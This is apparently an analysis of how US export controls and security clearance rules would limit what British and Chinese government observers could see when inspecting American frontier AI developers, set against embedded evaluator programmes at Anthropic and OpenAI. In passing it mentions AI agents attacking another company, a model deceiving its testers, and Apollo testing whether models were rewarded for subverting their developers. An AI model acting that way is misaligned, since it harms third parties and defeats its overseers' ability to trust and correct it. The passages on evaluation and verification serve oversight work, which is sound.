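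Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, lists among the unanswered questions whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. There are at least three possibilities. The framework may not cover foreign governments, in which case the September request was a separate decision. It may make foreign governments wait until American testers have finished, which would match what the official told Politico. Or it may require the US government's consent each time, which would be much more serious for the British evaluator because officials could withhold consent indefinitely.

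The October reversal does not settle the matter. It concerned British testing, and Conner still treated the question as open the day after Narayan's announcement. Another ally with its own testing institute would not know whether the concession applied to it.

The order describes a voluntary scheme, so a developer could ignore the framework, but doing so would be risky after the warning the head of BIS gave in Congress in July. The title of Conner's article calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, which seems a fair description for a foreign observer. A developer might conclude that export law allowed it to admit him and still turn him away because the White House had asked it to.

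### Whether the new evaluators may be foreign nationals

Developers have begun to admit resident evaluators whom they choose themselves. Anthropic said on 15 October that it had started to give a team from METR employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. A month later, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. Both companies had signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. Its signatories pledged, in Anthropic's words, to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators".

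The public accounts of these programmes cover expertise, conflicts of interest and trade secrets, but contain little about nationality. Anthropic asks for evaluators who know how to test frontier models and hold no shares in the company they are examining. Some people who meet these conditions are bound to be foreign. Apollo Research and Faculty both began in London. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business now owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator.

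Export law does not bar foreign nationals from working as evaluators, but it does not exempt evaluators either. OpenAI says its assessors may receive source code and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights from different stages of training), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Before showing these to a British researcher from Apollo who had no green card, OpenAI would have to ask the same questions about him as about a British employee. The accord does not change this, because companies cannot waive a licence requirement by agreement.

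A developer can also exclude a foreign evaluator even when no law requires it. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team, so it could turn down a Chinese researcher without having to explain why.

This power also makes the programme less useful to another government. A critic in California might be satisfied with an evaluator independent of OpenAI, but an official in Beijing would also want independence from the US government, which the accord does not promise. If OpenAI may refuse individuals, the official would suspect that it had admitted only the people least likely to find anything.

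American critics already make a milder form of this complaint. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees the company has not approved in advance. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

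The terms help indicate what a foreign government could expect. OpenAI chose these four organisations and has worked with at least two of them before. It would probably offer less to an official it had not chosen and whose government might favour its competitors.

### Reporting home

The main objection to foreign observers is that their governments send them to report back what they learn, whereas employees promise to keep information confidential. The better an observer does his job, the more his government learns about an American developer.

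Developers worry about leaks even when evaluators come from their own country. Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators might carry proprietary information to rivals, according to a Reuters article published in The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The remedies under discussion included having the developer's staff watch evaluators at work and preventing anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. These measures suit an organisation like METR, which depends on developers for access and would lose it if its staff leaked. A developer has much less leverage over the Chinese observer, who will go home to a government that wants its own AI companies to succeed and can question him for as long as it likes.

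Supporters can reply that an agreement need not let observers report everything they notice. The two governments could settle in advance what observers measure and what they may write down. If the agreement limited training, a report might give the number of chips in use, the total computing used and whether the company had exceeded the limit. It would leave out the model's design and the reasons a training run had failed.

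Apollo Research's work at OpenAI shows how outside observers might report on an AI company. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI testing four claims, including that OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting their developers. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. It may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

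The Chinese observer could work under similar rules. If the American side struck out a figure, he could tell Beijing that it had done so and how much less certain this made him. His government would at least know where the gap was and could decide whether to complain.

Limiting the observer's report answers part of the objection. It keeps documents and exact figures from leaving the building, and it gives the American side a clear breach to point to if other material turns up in Beijing. But a good engineer who spends four months near a training run will learn which methods the company has dropped, and he will remember them after he leaves.

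The protection is weakest when the observer needs to check the secret itself. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. The same overlap would occur under a treaty. To confirm how much computing a company has used, the observer may have to see how it divides work among its chips, which a competitor would also like to know.

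An agreed list of measurements would also miss whatever the negotiators had not thought of. Von Arx makes a similar case for interviewing employees, who can tell outside researchers what they are overlooking. More time on site would help, but an observer can easily have too much to read. When two METR researchers and a colleague from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, they spent six days on site and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. They admitted, in a passage quoted by Mother Jones, that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

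The developer could reveal less by having its own staff take the measurements and give the observer only the results. He would then learn few secrets, so export law, which depends on what he sees rather than what he reports, would be much less of an obstacle. But he would be relying on the honesty of the company he had come to check. The two governments could reduce this problem by letting him choose when the measurements are taken and inspect the equipment, although each of these rights would let him see a little more of the company's work.

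Agreed measurements work better for the British evaluator. He brings his own test, runs it on the model and can report a score without knowing how the company trained it. Even a score can have consequences that a developer would not choose. According to TRT Haber, the institute shared its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra with the British prime minister before he called for a clear line to keep AI under human control. The model also invented new methods of cyberattack while solving the test, and these are more sensitive than a score. An agreement would have to specify whether the evaluator could take a record of them back to London, since British intelligence might want to use them.

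## What an observer could see without a licence

A developer has to know what it may show an observer before it can agree on what the observer may report. People disagree about how much of a developer's work export law controls. Those who want to keep foreign nationals out treat almost everything inside a frontier developer as sensitive, including its choice of business partners. Khawam and Schnabel argue in Just Security that most employees never need controlled information, but that a small part of the work, such as testing what a model knows about weapons, can produce it unexpectedly. The case for observers depends on many of a developer's records being uncontrolled, because otherwise a Chinese observer could do his job only with a licence from the US government, whose promise he would be there to check.

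Information doesn't require an export licence just because it is secret. A developer can discuss confidential merger plans with a Chinese banker without one. Under the EAR, a developer needs a licence to show an observer something only if the observer is a foreign person, the material contains technology or source code subject to the EAR, the disclosure counts as a release, and sending that technology or source code to the observer's country would require a licence.

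### When looking counts as a release

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, technology or source code subject to the EAR is released when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals it, or when someone exchanges it with a foreign person in speech or writing.

An inspection is therefore a release only if it reveals something controlled. If the Chinese observer walks through a server hall, he sees racks, cables and cooling pipes, and could not design a chip from them. If he reads training code on an engineer's screen, the developer has released source code to him. Glimpsing the same screen from across the room would probably not be a release, since BIS has said that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily reveal the technology in it.

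Conversation is harder to control than a tour. An escort can keep the observer out of a room, but an engineer trying to be helpful may answer a question about the chips in more detail than the law allows.

Under the same section, anyone who uses "access information", such as a password or decryption key, to cause a release needs the same authorisation as someone who exports the technology directly. If the observer has a password but never opens the files, there is probably no release, because BIS does not count theoretical access as a release. The developer would need good logs to prove that the observer had not opened them.

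### What counts as technology

Under the EAR, information counts as "technology" only in relation to an item it helps people develop, produce, use or repair, so a developer has to work out what a document would help someone make or run. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, control lists set technical specifications for items and have subcategories for related software and technology. AI models, algorithms and training data may be controlled as either software or technology.

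In the classification number 4E001, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. The letter A marks equipment and D marks software, so an advanced AI server falls under 4A090 and some of its software under 4D090.

Technology with no entry on the list usually falls into a residual category called EAR99. It remains subject to the EAR, but a company can generally send it to most countries, including China, without a licence, unless the recipient or the intended use is prohibited. Much of what a frontier developer most wants to hide from competitors probably belongs in this category; a new training method, for example, may be very valuable without being necessary to make anything on the list.

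### Published information and fundamental research

According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, the EAR do not cover information that is available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination, including on open websites. The ITAR have a narrower exclusion for the "public domain", which depends on listed channels such as bookshops, public libraries and certain university research. Information on a website might therefore be exempt from the EAR but not from the ITAR.

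The exclusion for fundamental research covers work in science, engineering and mathematics that researchers ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep secret. A university study of how language models store facts would normally qualify, but a developer's work on an unreleased model normally would not, even if some of the same people did both. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) notes that a company's proprietary information and confidential test results generally do not meet the conditions for such exclusions.

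A confidentiality agreement cannot help here, because material shared on condition of secrecy is not public. Publication would work better where the developer can accept it. If a developer published its total computing use every month, the Chinese observer could read the figures in Beijing and would need to visit only to verify them.

### Computing, power and safety records

An observer checking a limit on training may need only a few figures. If a developer runs 50,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and is busy 40% of the time, the observer can multiply these figures to get about 10²⁶ operations and compare that total with the limit. Electricity records would help the observer judge whether the developer had left out some of the chips.

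None of these figures helps anyone design or build a chip, so they are probably not technology for any listed item, and neither observer should need a licence to see them. This is less certain for more detailed records. A log showing how the developer divided a training run among its chips would reveal something about the developer's methods and might count as technology, but it would probably still be unlisted unless it also included information on how to build or maintain a controlled computer.

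Safety documents are also mostly uncontrolled. Anyone may read a published safety policy or risk report. An unpublished report might reveal that a model deceived its testers in 3% of trials, or that managers postponed a release. This would embarrass the developer, but it is not information for making a controlled item. The exceptions are likely to be in the appendices, where testers may have copied a model's answers about pathogens or cyberattacks. The developer could remove those pages before giving the report to the observer, who would then have to trust the developer's description of them.

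### Training code and data

The deemed export rule expressly covers source code, and a developer's unpublished training code is subject to the EAR. However, the control list seems to have no entry specifically for AI training code. Even the 2025 control on weights did not necessarily extend to a model's architecture or ancillary code, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). The developer could therefore probably show most of its training code to either observer without a licence, though it would have commercial reasons not to.

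Encryption is one exception. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* has a separate definition of export for encryption, under which giving certain encryption code to either observer might count as an export because he works for a foreign government. A developer could usually avoid this by leaving the code out of the visit. It would also have to check whether the visit included software used to develop or produce advanced chips, which is listed separately.

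Training data can fall under the ITAR if it comes from military work. According to JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies*, a dataset that reflects the performance of a listed weapons system may be technical data, depending on the information it contains rather than its file type. A developer that trained a model on missile test results would therefore need the State Department's permission before showing the results even to the British evaluator.

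### Model weights, from January 2025 to November 2026

For almost two years the control list had an entry for model weights, although the government never enforced it. The Biden administration created the entry, 4E091, in the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which it released on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The entry covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer has not published.

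Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that the entry covered closed models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations, roughly twice as many as the most advanced models of the time. BIS thought no existing model met the threshold. The entry left out closed models less powerful than the best open ones, since a foreign government could download an equivalent open model. It also made an allowance for companies that built on an open model and added only a limited amount of training. Law firms reported different sizes for this allowance. Perkins Coie gave 25% of the total training, and Mondaq gave 10%.

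A company needed a licence to send these weights anywhere. The one exception was for recipients based in the United States or 18 partner countries, who had to store the weights securely. BIS would by default refuse applications for recipients based elsewhere. The entry also applied to models trained abroad on American-controlled chips.

The rule was much more lenient towards employees than visitors. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) describes an exemption for disclosures to foreign nationals who were "permanent regular employees" of organisations based in the partner countries, and Perkins Coie includes the United States among those countries. The Indian engineer at an American developer and a Chinese colleague could therefore both have worked with the weights without a licence. The British evaluator might have qualified as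 a permanent employee of a British organisation, if a government institute counted as an organisation under the rule. The Chinese observer would have needed a licence that BIS expected to refuse.

None of this took practical effect. According to GAO, companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) records that on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply the rule in the meantime.

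The entry nevertheless remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. National Law Review warned in July 2026 that the department could revive the control without notice or a new rule. It also reported GAO's conclusion that the May 2025 announcement was a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. In August, Miller & Chevalier (2026) still found no formal rescission. The June order against Anthropic did not rely on 4E091. Mayer Brown points out that the 2025 rule covered weights and left open whether a whole model is technology, so it was new for the department to treat the model itself as the controlled item.

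BIS removed 4E091 through an interim rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also removed the provision on models trained abroad. No entry now names model weights, so a developer probably needs no licence to show them to either observer unless BIS sends it a letter like the one Anthropic received.

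This answer is less secure than the one for power records. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the government's retreat in 2025 left its legal authority intact, and the same seems true of the formal removal. The legal status of weights is also unclear again. Weights resemble object code, which the deemed export rule excludes, in that a machine runs them and a person cannot usefully read them. BIS in effect rejected that comparison when it listed weights as technology, but that entry is gone, so a lawyer could raise the argument again.

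An observer rarely needs the weights. If he wants to confirm that the model he tested is the one on sale, the developer can compute a hash of each weight file, which is a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. Nobody can reconstruct the model from the hash.

### Chips and data centres

Designs for advanced AI chips are the clearest example of controlled technology at a developer. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022) lists the entries, including 3E001, 4E001 and 4D090, that BIS created or amended in October 2022 to cover the development and production of these chips and the computers that contain them. A developer that designs its own chips will hold a lot of this technology. One that buys all its chips from Nvidia will mainly have manuals and purchase records, which reveal much less about how to make the chips.

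These chip controls restrict exports to China but not to Britain, so it matters a great deal to the Chinese observer whether the 2022 exemption for deemed exports still stands.

The deemed export exemption for chips probably still applies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the chip controls in October 2023 through *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In 2024 the Commerce Department's inspector general was still pressing BIS to reduce the risk created by the exemption, which would make little sense if BIS had already ended it. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* describes similar allowances in a September 2024 rule, in which BIS excluded some deemed exports and gave others a general licence to avoid disrupting research. Holland & Knight's list of the main changes in November 2026 does not include an end to the exemption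 for chips.

This evidence is indirect, so a developer should check the licence requirements in the current text of section 742.6 before relying on the exemption. The exemption also applies only to the chip controls introduced in 2022. A document about chips may contain technology that BIS controls for an older reason, and the developer would need to check that control separately.

The rest of the November rule concerns data centres abroad. Companies in China could not lawfully buy the best American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in countries such as Malaysia. BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows the centre will give companies based in China or certain other restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) estimates that 758 of Nvidia's H100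 chips would exceed the limit. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS can regulate such access without the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed.

National Law Review interprets the rule as excluding data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. An observer could therefore tour an American data centre, count its racks and read its meters without falling under the new control. The building's layout and cooling are mostly ordinary engineering, although the operator may not want a foreign government to know where guards are posted.

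### When the model supplies the controlled information

The developer can examine everything described so far before the observer arrives, but it cannot examine a model's answer in advance because the answer does not exist until somebody asks a question. Khawam and Schnabel argue that the answer can itself be controlled technology. Both the EAR and the ITAR define controlled information by its content, so a design for a missile guidance system has the same legal status whether an engineer drew it or a model generated it.

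The Law Reform Institute, where Khawam and Schnabel both work, tested this with an expert who had previously helped the State Department decide what falls under the ITAR. The researchers asked publicly available models from four leading American developers plain questions about several categories of weapons, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. Every model gave information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category. The researchers did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct, and they kept the categories secret, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the work. The test also does not show how often models produce controlled information.

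Models learn mostly from public text, and an observer who sees a model repeat a paragraph from a library book has received public information. But Khawam and Schnabel argue that a model can also combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published. A private answer to one user is not publication, even if anyone could have opened an account and asked the same question.

Neither the State Department nor BIS has issued authoritative guidance on model answers, and both have let developers serve foreign customers for years. If the argument is right, developers may have been making unlicensed exports all that time. A court might hesitate to accept that, though the agencies' silence does not amount to permission.

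If the British evaluator tricks a model into explaining a controlled device, Just Security's article on outputs would treat the developer as the exporter, because it built the system and gave him access. Civil liability under export law is strict, so the trick would not automatically excuse the company. The evaluator may also be liable, since section 734.15 requires authorisation for an act that causes a release "to yourself".

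### Tests of biological, cyber and nuclear knowledge

Safety testers deliberately ask for controlled information, which an ordinary user may never do. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, they may ask it to design a pathogen's genetic sequence, write a laboratory protocol or solve problems that arise during the work. A better test is more likely to make the model release controlled technology to the person running it.

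Export rules can cover the prompts and reports as well as the answers. In an example from Bloomfield and colleagues, the EAR may apply when a Canadian writes prompts to draw out instructions for making ricin. An American may need authorisation under the ITAR to give a British colleague a test that reveals how to weaponise anthrax. One round of testing could therefore involve several exports to different people and applications to two departments.

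Under the EAR, a company needs no licence to release certain biological technology to nationals of countries in the Australia Group, an association of 43 members that tries to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The group includes Britain but not China. The ITAR are much stricter. They have some exemptions for Britain, Canada and Australia, but these exclude controlled information about biological agents, so the developer would need the State Department's authorisation to share it with the British evaluator. The department's policy is to refuse authorisation for the Chinese observer.

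Authorisation can take a month or more, while developers often want to finish testing within weeks. OpenAI complained to the White House in October 2025 that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". The company had a commercial interest in fewer rules, but the mismatch in timing seems real.

While in San Francisco, the evaluator is also subject to the EAR's ban on US persons supporting the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think a genuine safety test should not count as support, which is surely the sensible reading. They would like BIS to confirm this so that testers don't have to fear prison for doing their jobs.

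Cyber tests are harder to classify. The EAR control some attack tools, but a model can find a flaw in a web server without explaining how to build such a tool. Many answers will resemble published security research. Others may contain a new method of attack, as in the British institute's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, and a developer would need a specialist to decide whether the export list covers it.

Testing an AI model's nuclear knowledge may involve more than export law. An answer about weapon design could be Restricted Data, which an export licence does not entitle anyone to see.

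The developer can reduce these problems by having Americans run the most dangerous tests and giving the foreign observer only the scores. Learning that the model answered 140 of 200 questions correctly does not teach him how to make a toxin. However, he would have to trust the graders, and he would not see why the model failed the other 60 questions. An expert reading the full answers might notice that it failed them because of one small mistake that a competent chemist would correct.

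### What the two visitors could see

The table covers what each man sees in the United States. It assumes that the evaluator has only ever been British, the observer has only ever been Chinese, and BIS has not sent the developer a letter imposing extra requirements.

| What the developer holds | Likely classification | British evaluator | Chinese observer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts, running times and power records | Not technology for a listed item | No licence | No licence | Fairly high |
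| Published safety documents | Outside the EAR | No licence | No licence | High |
| Unpublished safety documents, without dangerous details | Not technology for a listed item | No licence | No licence | Fairly high |
| Training code, without encryption or military material | Unlisted source code | Probably no licence | Probably no licence | Moderate |
| Model weights | Probably unlisted technology since November 2026 | Probably no licence | Probably no licence | Moderate |
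| Designs of advanced AI chips | Listed technology | No licence under the 2022 chip controls | Probably no licence under those controls, if the exemption stands | Fairly low |
| Layout of a US data centre | Mostly unlisted | No licence | Probably no licence | Fairly high |
| Everyday model answers | Mostly public or unlisted | Usually no licence | Usually no licence | Fairly high |
| Answers in biological tests | EAR technology or ITAR technical data | Often no licence under the EAR; authorisation under the ITAR | Licence under the EAR; probable refusal under the ITAR | High that some are controlled, low for any one answer |
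| Answers in cyber tests | Sometimes listed technology | May need a licence | May need a licence | Low |
| Answers about nuclear weapons | Possibly Restricted Data | An export licence may not be enough | An export licence may not be enough | Moderate |

The purpose of the visit can therefore matter more than the visitor's country. A Chinese observer checking a limit on training could do much of his work with chip counts and power records, which probably need no licence. A British evaluator comes from a close ally, but his work may involve the company's most tightly controlled information.

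The table covers only what export law requires. The US government might still not welcome the Chinese observer, and the developer might not show him its code. BIS could also change several of the table's answers by sending one letter.

### Taking notes home

Export law treats showing a document to a foreign observer in California and carrying notes about it to Beijing as separate acts. If the document contains controlled technology, the developer makes a deemed export by showing it to the observer. If his notes contain that technology, flying home with them or emailing them to his ministry is an ordinary export from the United States.

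An American inspector working for a British institute can see the technology in San Francisco without a deemed export, but may need a licence to email the details to London.

The distinction matters most for the chip designs. If the 2022 exemption still stands, the Chinese observer may be able to study them in the developer's office without a licence under the chip controls. The exemption does not cover sending them to China, so he would need a licence to take detailed notes home. Notes recording only how many chips he had counted would not raise this problem. The developer could check his notebook before he left, but the person checking would need to know which notes required a licence.

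Section 744.22, the military intelligence rule cited in the letter to Anthropic, could also require a licence, even for unlisted technology, if the developer knew that the observer's report would go to a Chinese military intelligence agency. A developer might reasonably ask the American government who in Beijing would read the reports before letting the observer take away any technical material.

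The observer will also remember some of what he has seen. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) treated it as a release of technology when someone applied abroad personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States. The present section no longer lists this separately, but it covers spoken exchanges with foreign persons abroad, so explaining a controlled chip design from memory to an engineer in Beijing could still be a release. The US government would have great difficulty proving this or punishing him, so it would be wise to assume that he will repeat whatever the developer lets him learn.

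## Whether an observer would need a security clearance

An observer needs a security clearance only if the work they have come to check is classified, and most work at frontier developers probably isn't. A developer cannot classify its own secrets. A 1995 presidential order, available from GovInfo, applied only to information that the US government owned, controlled or produced, or that others produced for it. President Obama's 2009 order, which replaced it and is reproduced in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information*, kept that condition. A new training method that OpenAI pays for and keeps to itself is therefore a trade secret rather than classified information. Nuclear weapons information is an exception.

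### How much frontier work is classified

The clearest examples of classified work are military contracts. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to run AI on its classified networks, according to Telegraph India's *Pentagon signs deals with top AI firms for classified networks*. Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies* adds that Oracle joined later and that officials gave little detail about how the military would use the tools. The Pentagon left out Anthropic because of their dispute over military uses. Before the dispute, Anthropic's Claude was one of the few models available in classified settings, mostly through Palantir's Maven platform, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*.

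Running a model on a classified network does not make the model classified elsewhere. Nvidia's agreement centres on its Nemotron models, which are open, so a Chinese engineer can download and inspect them. If the military trained its own copy on intelligence reports, that copy might well be classified, but the original would not be.

Some testing is classified too. President Trump's June order, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) points out that developers without clearances may never learn how their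 own models scored.

The White House memorandum of 5 June goes further, giving officials 90 days to issue a classified annex and to plan AI computing facilities with high security requirements, and 120 days to submit standard testing methods at "appropriate classification levels". These instructions concern the government's own use of AI, but the new facilities could eventually be used for work that developers now do in ordinary data centres.

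There seem to be no public figures for how many of developers' staff hold clearances or what share of their work is classified. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) drew on military records about OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that The Intercept had to sue to obtain. The best evidence that the classified share is small is that developers employ many foreign nationals on their main models. If training those models were classified, almost none of these employees could get access.

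### Who can get a clearance

*Executive Order 12968* (Federal Register, 1995) allows a person to see classified information only if an agency has investigated her and found her eligible, she needs the particular information for her work, and she has signed a nondisclosure agreement. With narrow exceptions, only US citizens are eligible. The order requires officials to look for signs of conflicting allegiances and "potential for coercion", and to resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

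Clearance rules and export law treat green-card holders differently. A green card would free the Indian engineer from the deemed export rule, but she could not get a clearance until she became a citizen. An American born in Wuhan can get one because the order forbids discrimination by national origin. Investigators would probably ask about her parents there, though.

| Person | Export licence to see controlled technology in the United States | Personnel clearance |
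|---|---|---|
| US citizen born in China | Never | Possible |
| Indian citizen with a green card | Never | Not possible |
| Indian engineer on an H-1B visa | Sometimes | Not possible |
| British government evaluator | Sometimes | Not possible, but Britain can vouch for him |
| Chinese government observer | Sometimes | Not possible |

An American inspector working for an international body is a harder case. As a citizen, she could hold a clearance, but she would also need the information for a US government purpose, and checking on the US government for another organisation does not seem to be one. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles most contractors' clearances, allows Americans whom NATO employs directly to see only US classified information that the government has already authorised for release to NATO (*Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*).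 The government could easily apply the same rule to Americans working for an AI inspectorate.

The 1995 order also forbids agencies to grant a clearance just to make it easier for an employee to move around a building, if they can reasonably prevent the employee from seeing classified information. A company is supposed to lock up classified documents rather than get clearances for everyone who passes near them.

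### The exception for non-citizens

A non-citizen can sometimes get a limited access authorization, which permits access to specified classified information for one project. DCSA emphasises that this is not a clearance. The authorization ends with the project, and any access beyond its scope counts as a compromise of classified information.

Part 117 of title 32, the government's rulebook for contractors that handle classified information, sets the conditions. Under the version in eCFR, the person must have unusual skills that a specific government contract urgently needs, and there must be no suitable American readily available. The 1995 order also requires that investigators be able to check the previous ten years of the person's life, although an agency head can make exceptions.

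The authorization covers information only up to Secret, the middle of the three levels of classification. It cannot cover Top Secret material, intelligence information, codes and secure communications, Restricted Data, or anything the US government has not decided it can release to the person's country. If the Indian engineer were the only available expert on a method the Pentagon needed, she might be allowed to work on a Secret project, but only with information the government was willing to give India.

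Before applying for the authorization, her employer would also need a written disclosure decision or a State Department export licence, because the authorization does not itself permit exports. DCSA then requires an investigation as thorough as the one for a Top Secret clearance, even though she could see nothing above Secret.

This exception would rarely help a foreign observer, because it exists for people whose skills an American project needs, and an observer works for someone else. It would be even harder to use for the Chinese observer, because little classified information about AI is likely to be releasable to China and American investigators could not easily interview his neighbours in Beijing.

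### What a cleared company must do about foreign influence

A developer needs a facility clearance before anyone on its staff can see classified information under a contract. Under Part 117, permission to store classified material is a separate decision, so a company may have cleared staff who do all their classified work on a government site. The eCFR definition of "contracts or agreements" includes memoranda of understanding, so a developer that signed only a testing memorandum with an agency could fall under the rules if the testing was classified.

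Before granting a company a facility clearance, the government examines foreign ownership, control or influence. It asks whether a foreign interest has the power to direct the company's decisions in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. That power may come from shares, a contract, debts or the right to appoint a director. Officials also consider the foreign country's record of espionage.

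Foreign investment does not automatically disqualify a company. If a foreign fund were entitled to a seat on a developer's board but did not control the developer, the government might accept a security control agreement, under which at least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director. If the fund did control the developer, it might have to give its voting rights to cleared US citizens acting as proxies. The government can also ask a company to separate its classified business from the rest.

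An agreement to admit observers might matter in this review. A Chinese observer who could only read meters and ask questions would have no power to direct the developer. But if the agreement let the Chinese government stop a training run whenever he reported a breach, a reviewer could reasonably say that a foreign government had acquired influence through a contract. The two governments could avoid this by having his report sent to the US government, which would give the developer any order to stop.

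Companies with one of these ownership agreements must also have a technology control plan approved by DCSA or another responsible agency. The plan covers visitors and all employees who are not US citizens, including permanent residents, and may require distinctive badges, escorts and separate work areas. The government can impose any further restrictions on a cleared company that it thinks necessary to protect classified information. An administration that disliked an observer could use this power to press the developer to keep him away.

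### How a foreign official visits a cleared site

Foreign officials do see classified information at American companies, but they gain access through a different process from employees. The visitor's own government, usually through its embassy, asks the US government to approve the visit. According to a security handbook published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), this request lets American officials consider what the company may disclose and lets the foreign government give a security assurance for its visitor.

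The US government can respond in three ways under part 117:

- It can approve the visit and specify what the company may disclose. The company can still refuse to receive the visitor.
- It can deny the request. The company may then receive him, but may disclose only public information during the visit.
- It can decline to decide because the visit does not support a US government programme. The company may still go ahead if it has an export authorisation for the information and the foreign government has given its security assurance.

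A denial could therefore leave an observer worse off than if he had never asked. Most of a developer's chip counts and power records probably need no export licence, so the company could show them to the Chinese observer on an ordinary visit. But if his embassy requested a classified visit and the US government denied the request, the company could not show him those unpublished records during that visit. Planning an unclassified visit from the start would be safer.

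A long-term classified assignment needs an approved request and must be essential under a contract or an agreement between governments. The company must also give advance notice to the agency that oversees its clearance. A developer therefore could not host the British evaluator in its classified office for a year just because both sides found the arrangement useful.

With ordinary visitors, the host's main task is to keep classified information out of their sight and hearing. Government advice reproduced in AAU's *foreign visits* warns contractors that foreign delegations often use visits to seek sensitive information. It tells contractors to send the visitors' names to the security agency early and to walk the route beforehand. On that walk, an escort might find that a classified meeting can be heard through a door, and choose another corridor.

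### When an ally can vouch for its own citizen

Even an official with a clearance from his own government can see American classified information only if the US government decides to release it to that government. For military information, the National Disclosure Policy sets the highest classification level that US officials may release to each country on each subject. A committee led by the Defense Department considers exceptions. The policy is not public, so a foreign government cannot look up what its officials could see. Intelligence agencies have separate rules, which might apply to the NSA's test results.

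According to a training chapter from the Defense Department's university for security cooperation (DSCU, 2024), the two basic questions in decisions to share defence technology are how the United States would benefit and whether the recipient could protect what it received. A British evaluator has a good case on both, because he may find a flaw that American testers missed and Britain has protected American secrets for decades.

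The United States has general security agreements with Britain and many other countries, in which each side promises to protect the other's classified information. These agreements let a government vouch for its own citizens, so the British government can investigate the evaluator and tell the US government his clearance level. The US government relies on that assurance instead of repeating the investigation. If he once lived in California, the 1995 order lets the FBI check his years there at Britain's request, with his consent.

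The United States has no such agreement with China. Beijing could certify that its observer was trustworthy, but this would only show that the Chinese government trusted him. The question about protection also makes little sense here, because the United States would worry about what the Chinese government itself did with the information.

American negotiators therefore need a disclosure decision before they offer another government access to a classified site. The Defense Department's contract management agency, DCMA, instructs its staff in a manual not to give foreign officials a "false impression" that the United States is willing to make an arrangement involving eventual disclosure. If a diplomat promised that observers could "see everything", another department might refuse to allow it.

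### Nuclear information that nobody in government wrote

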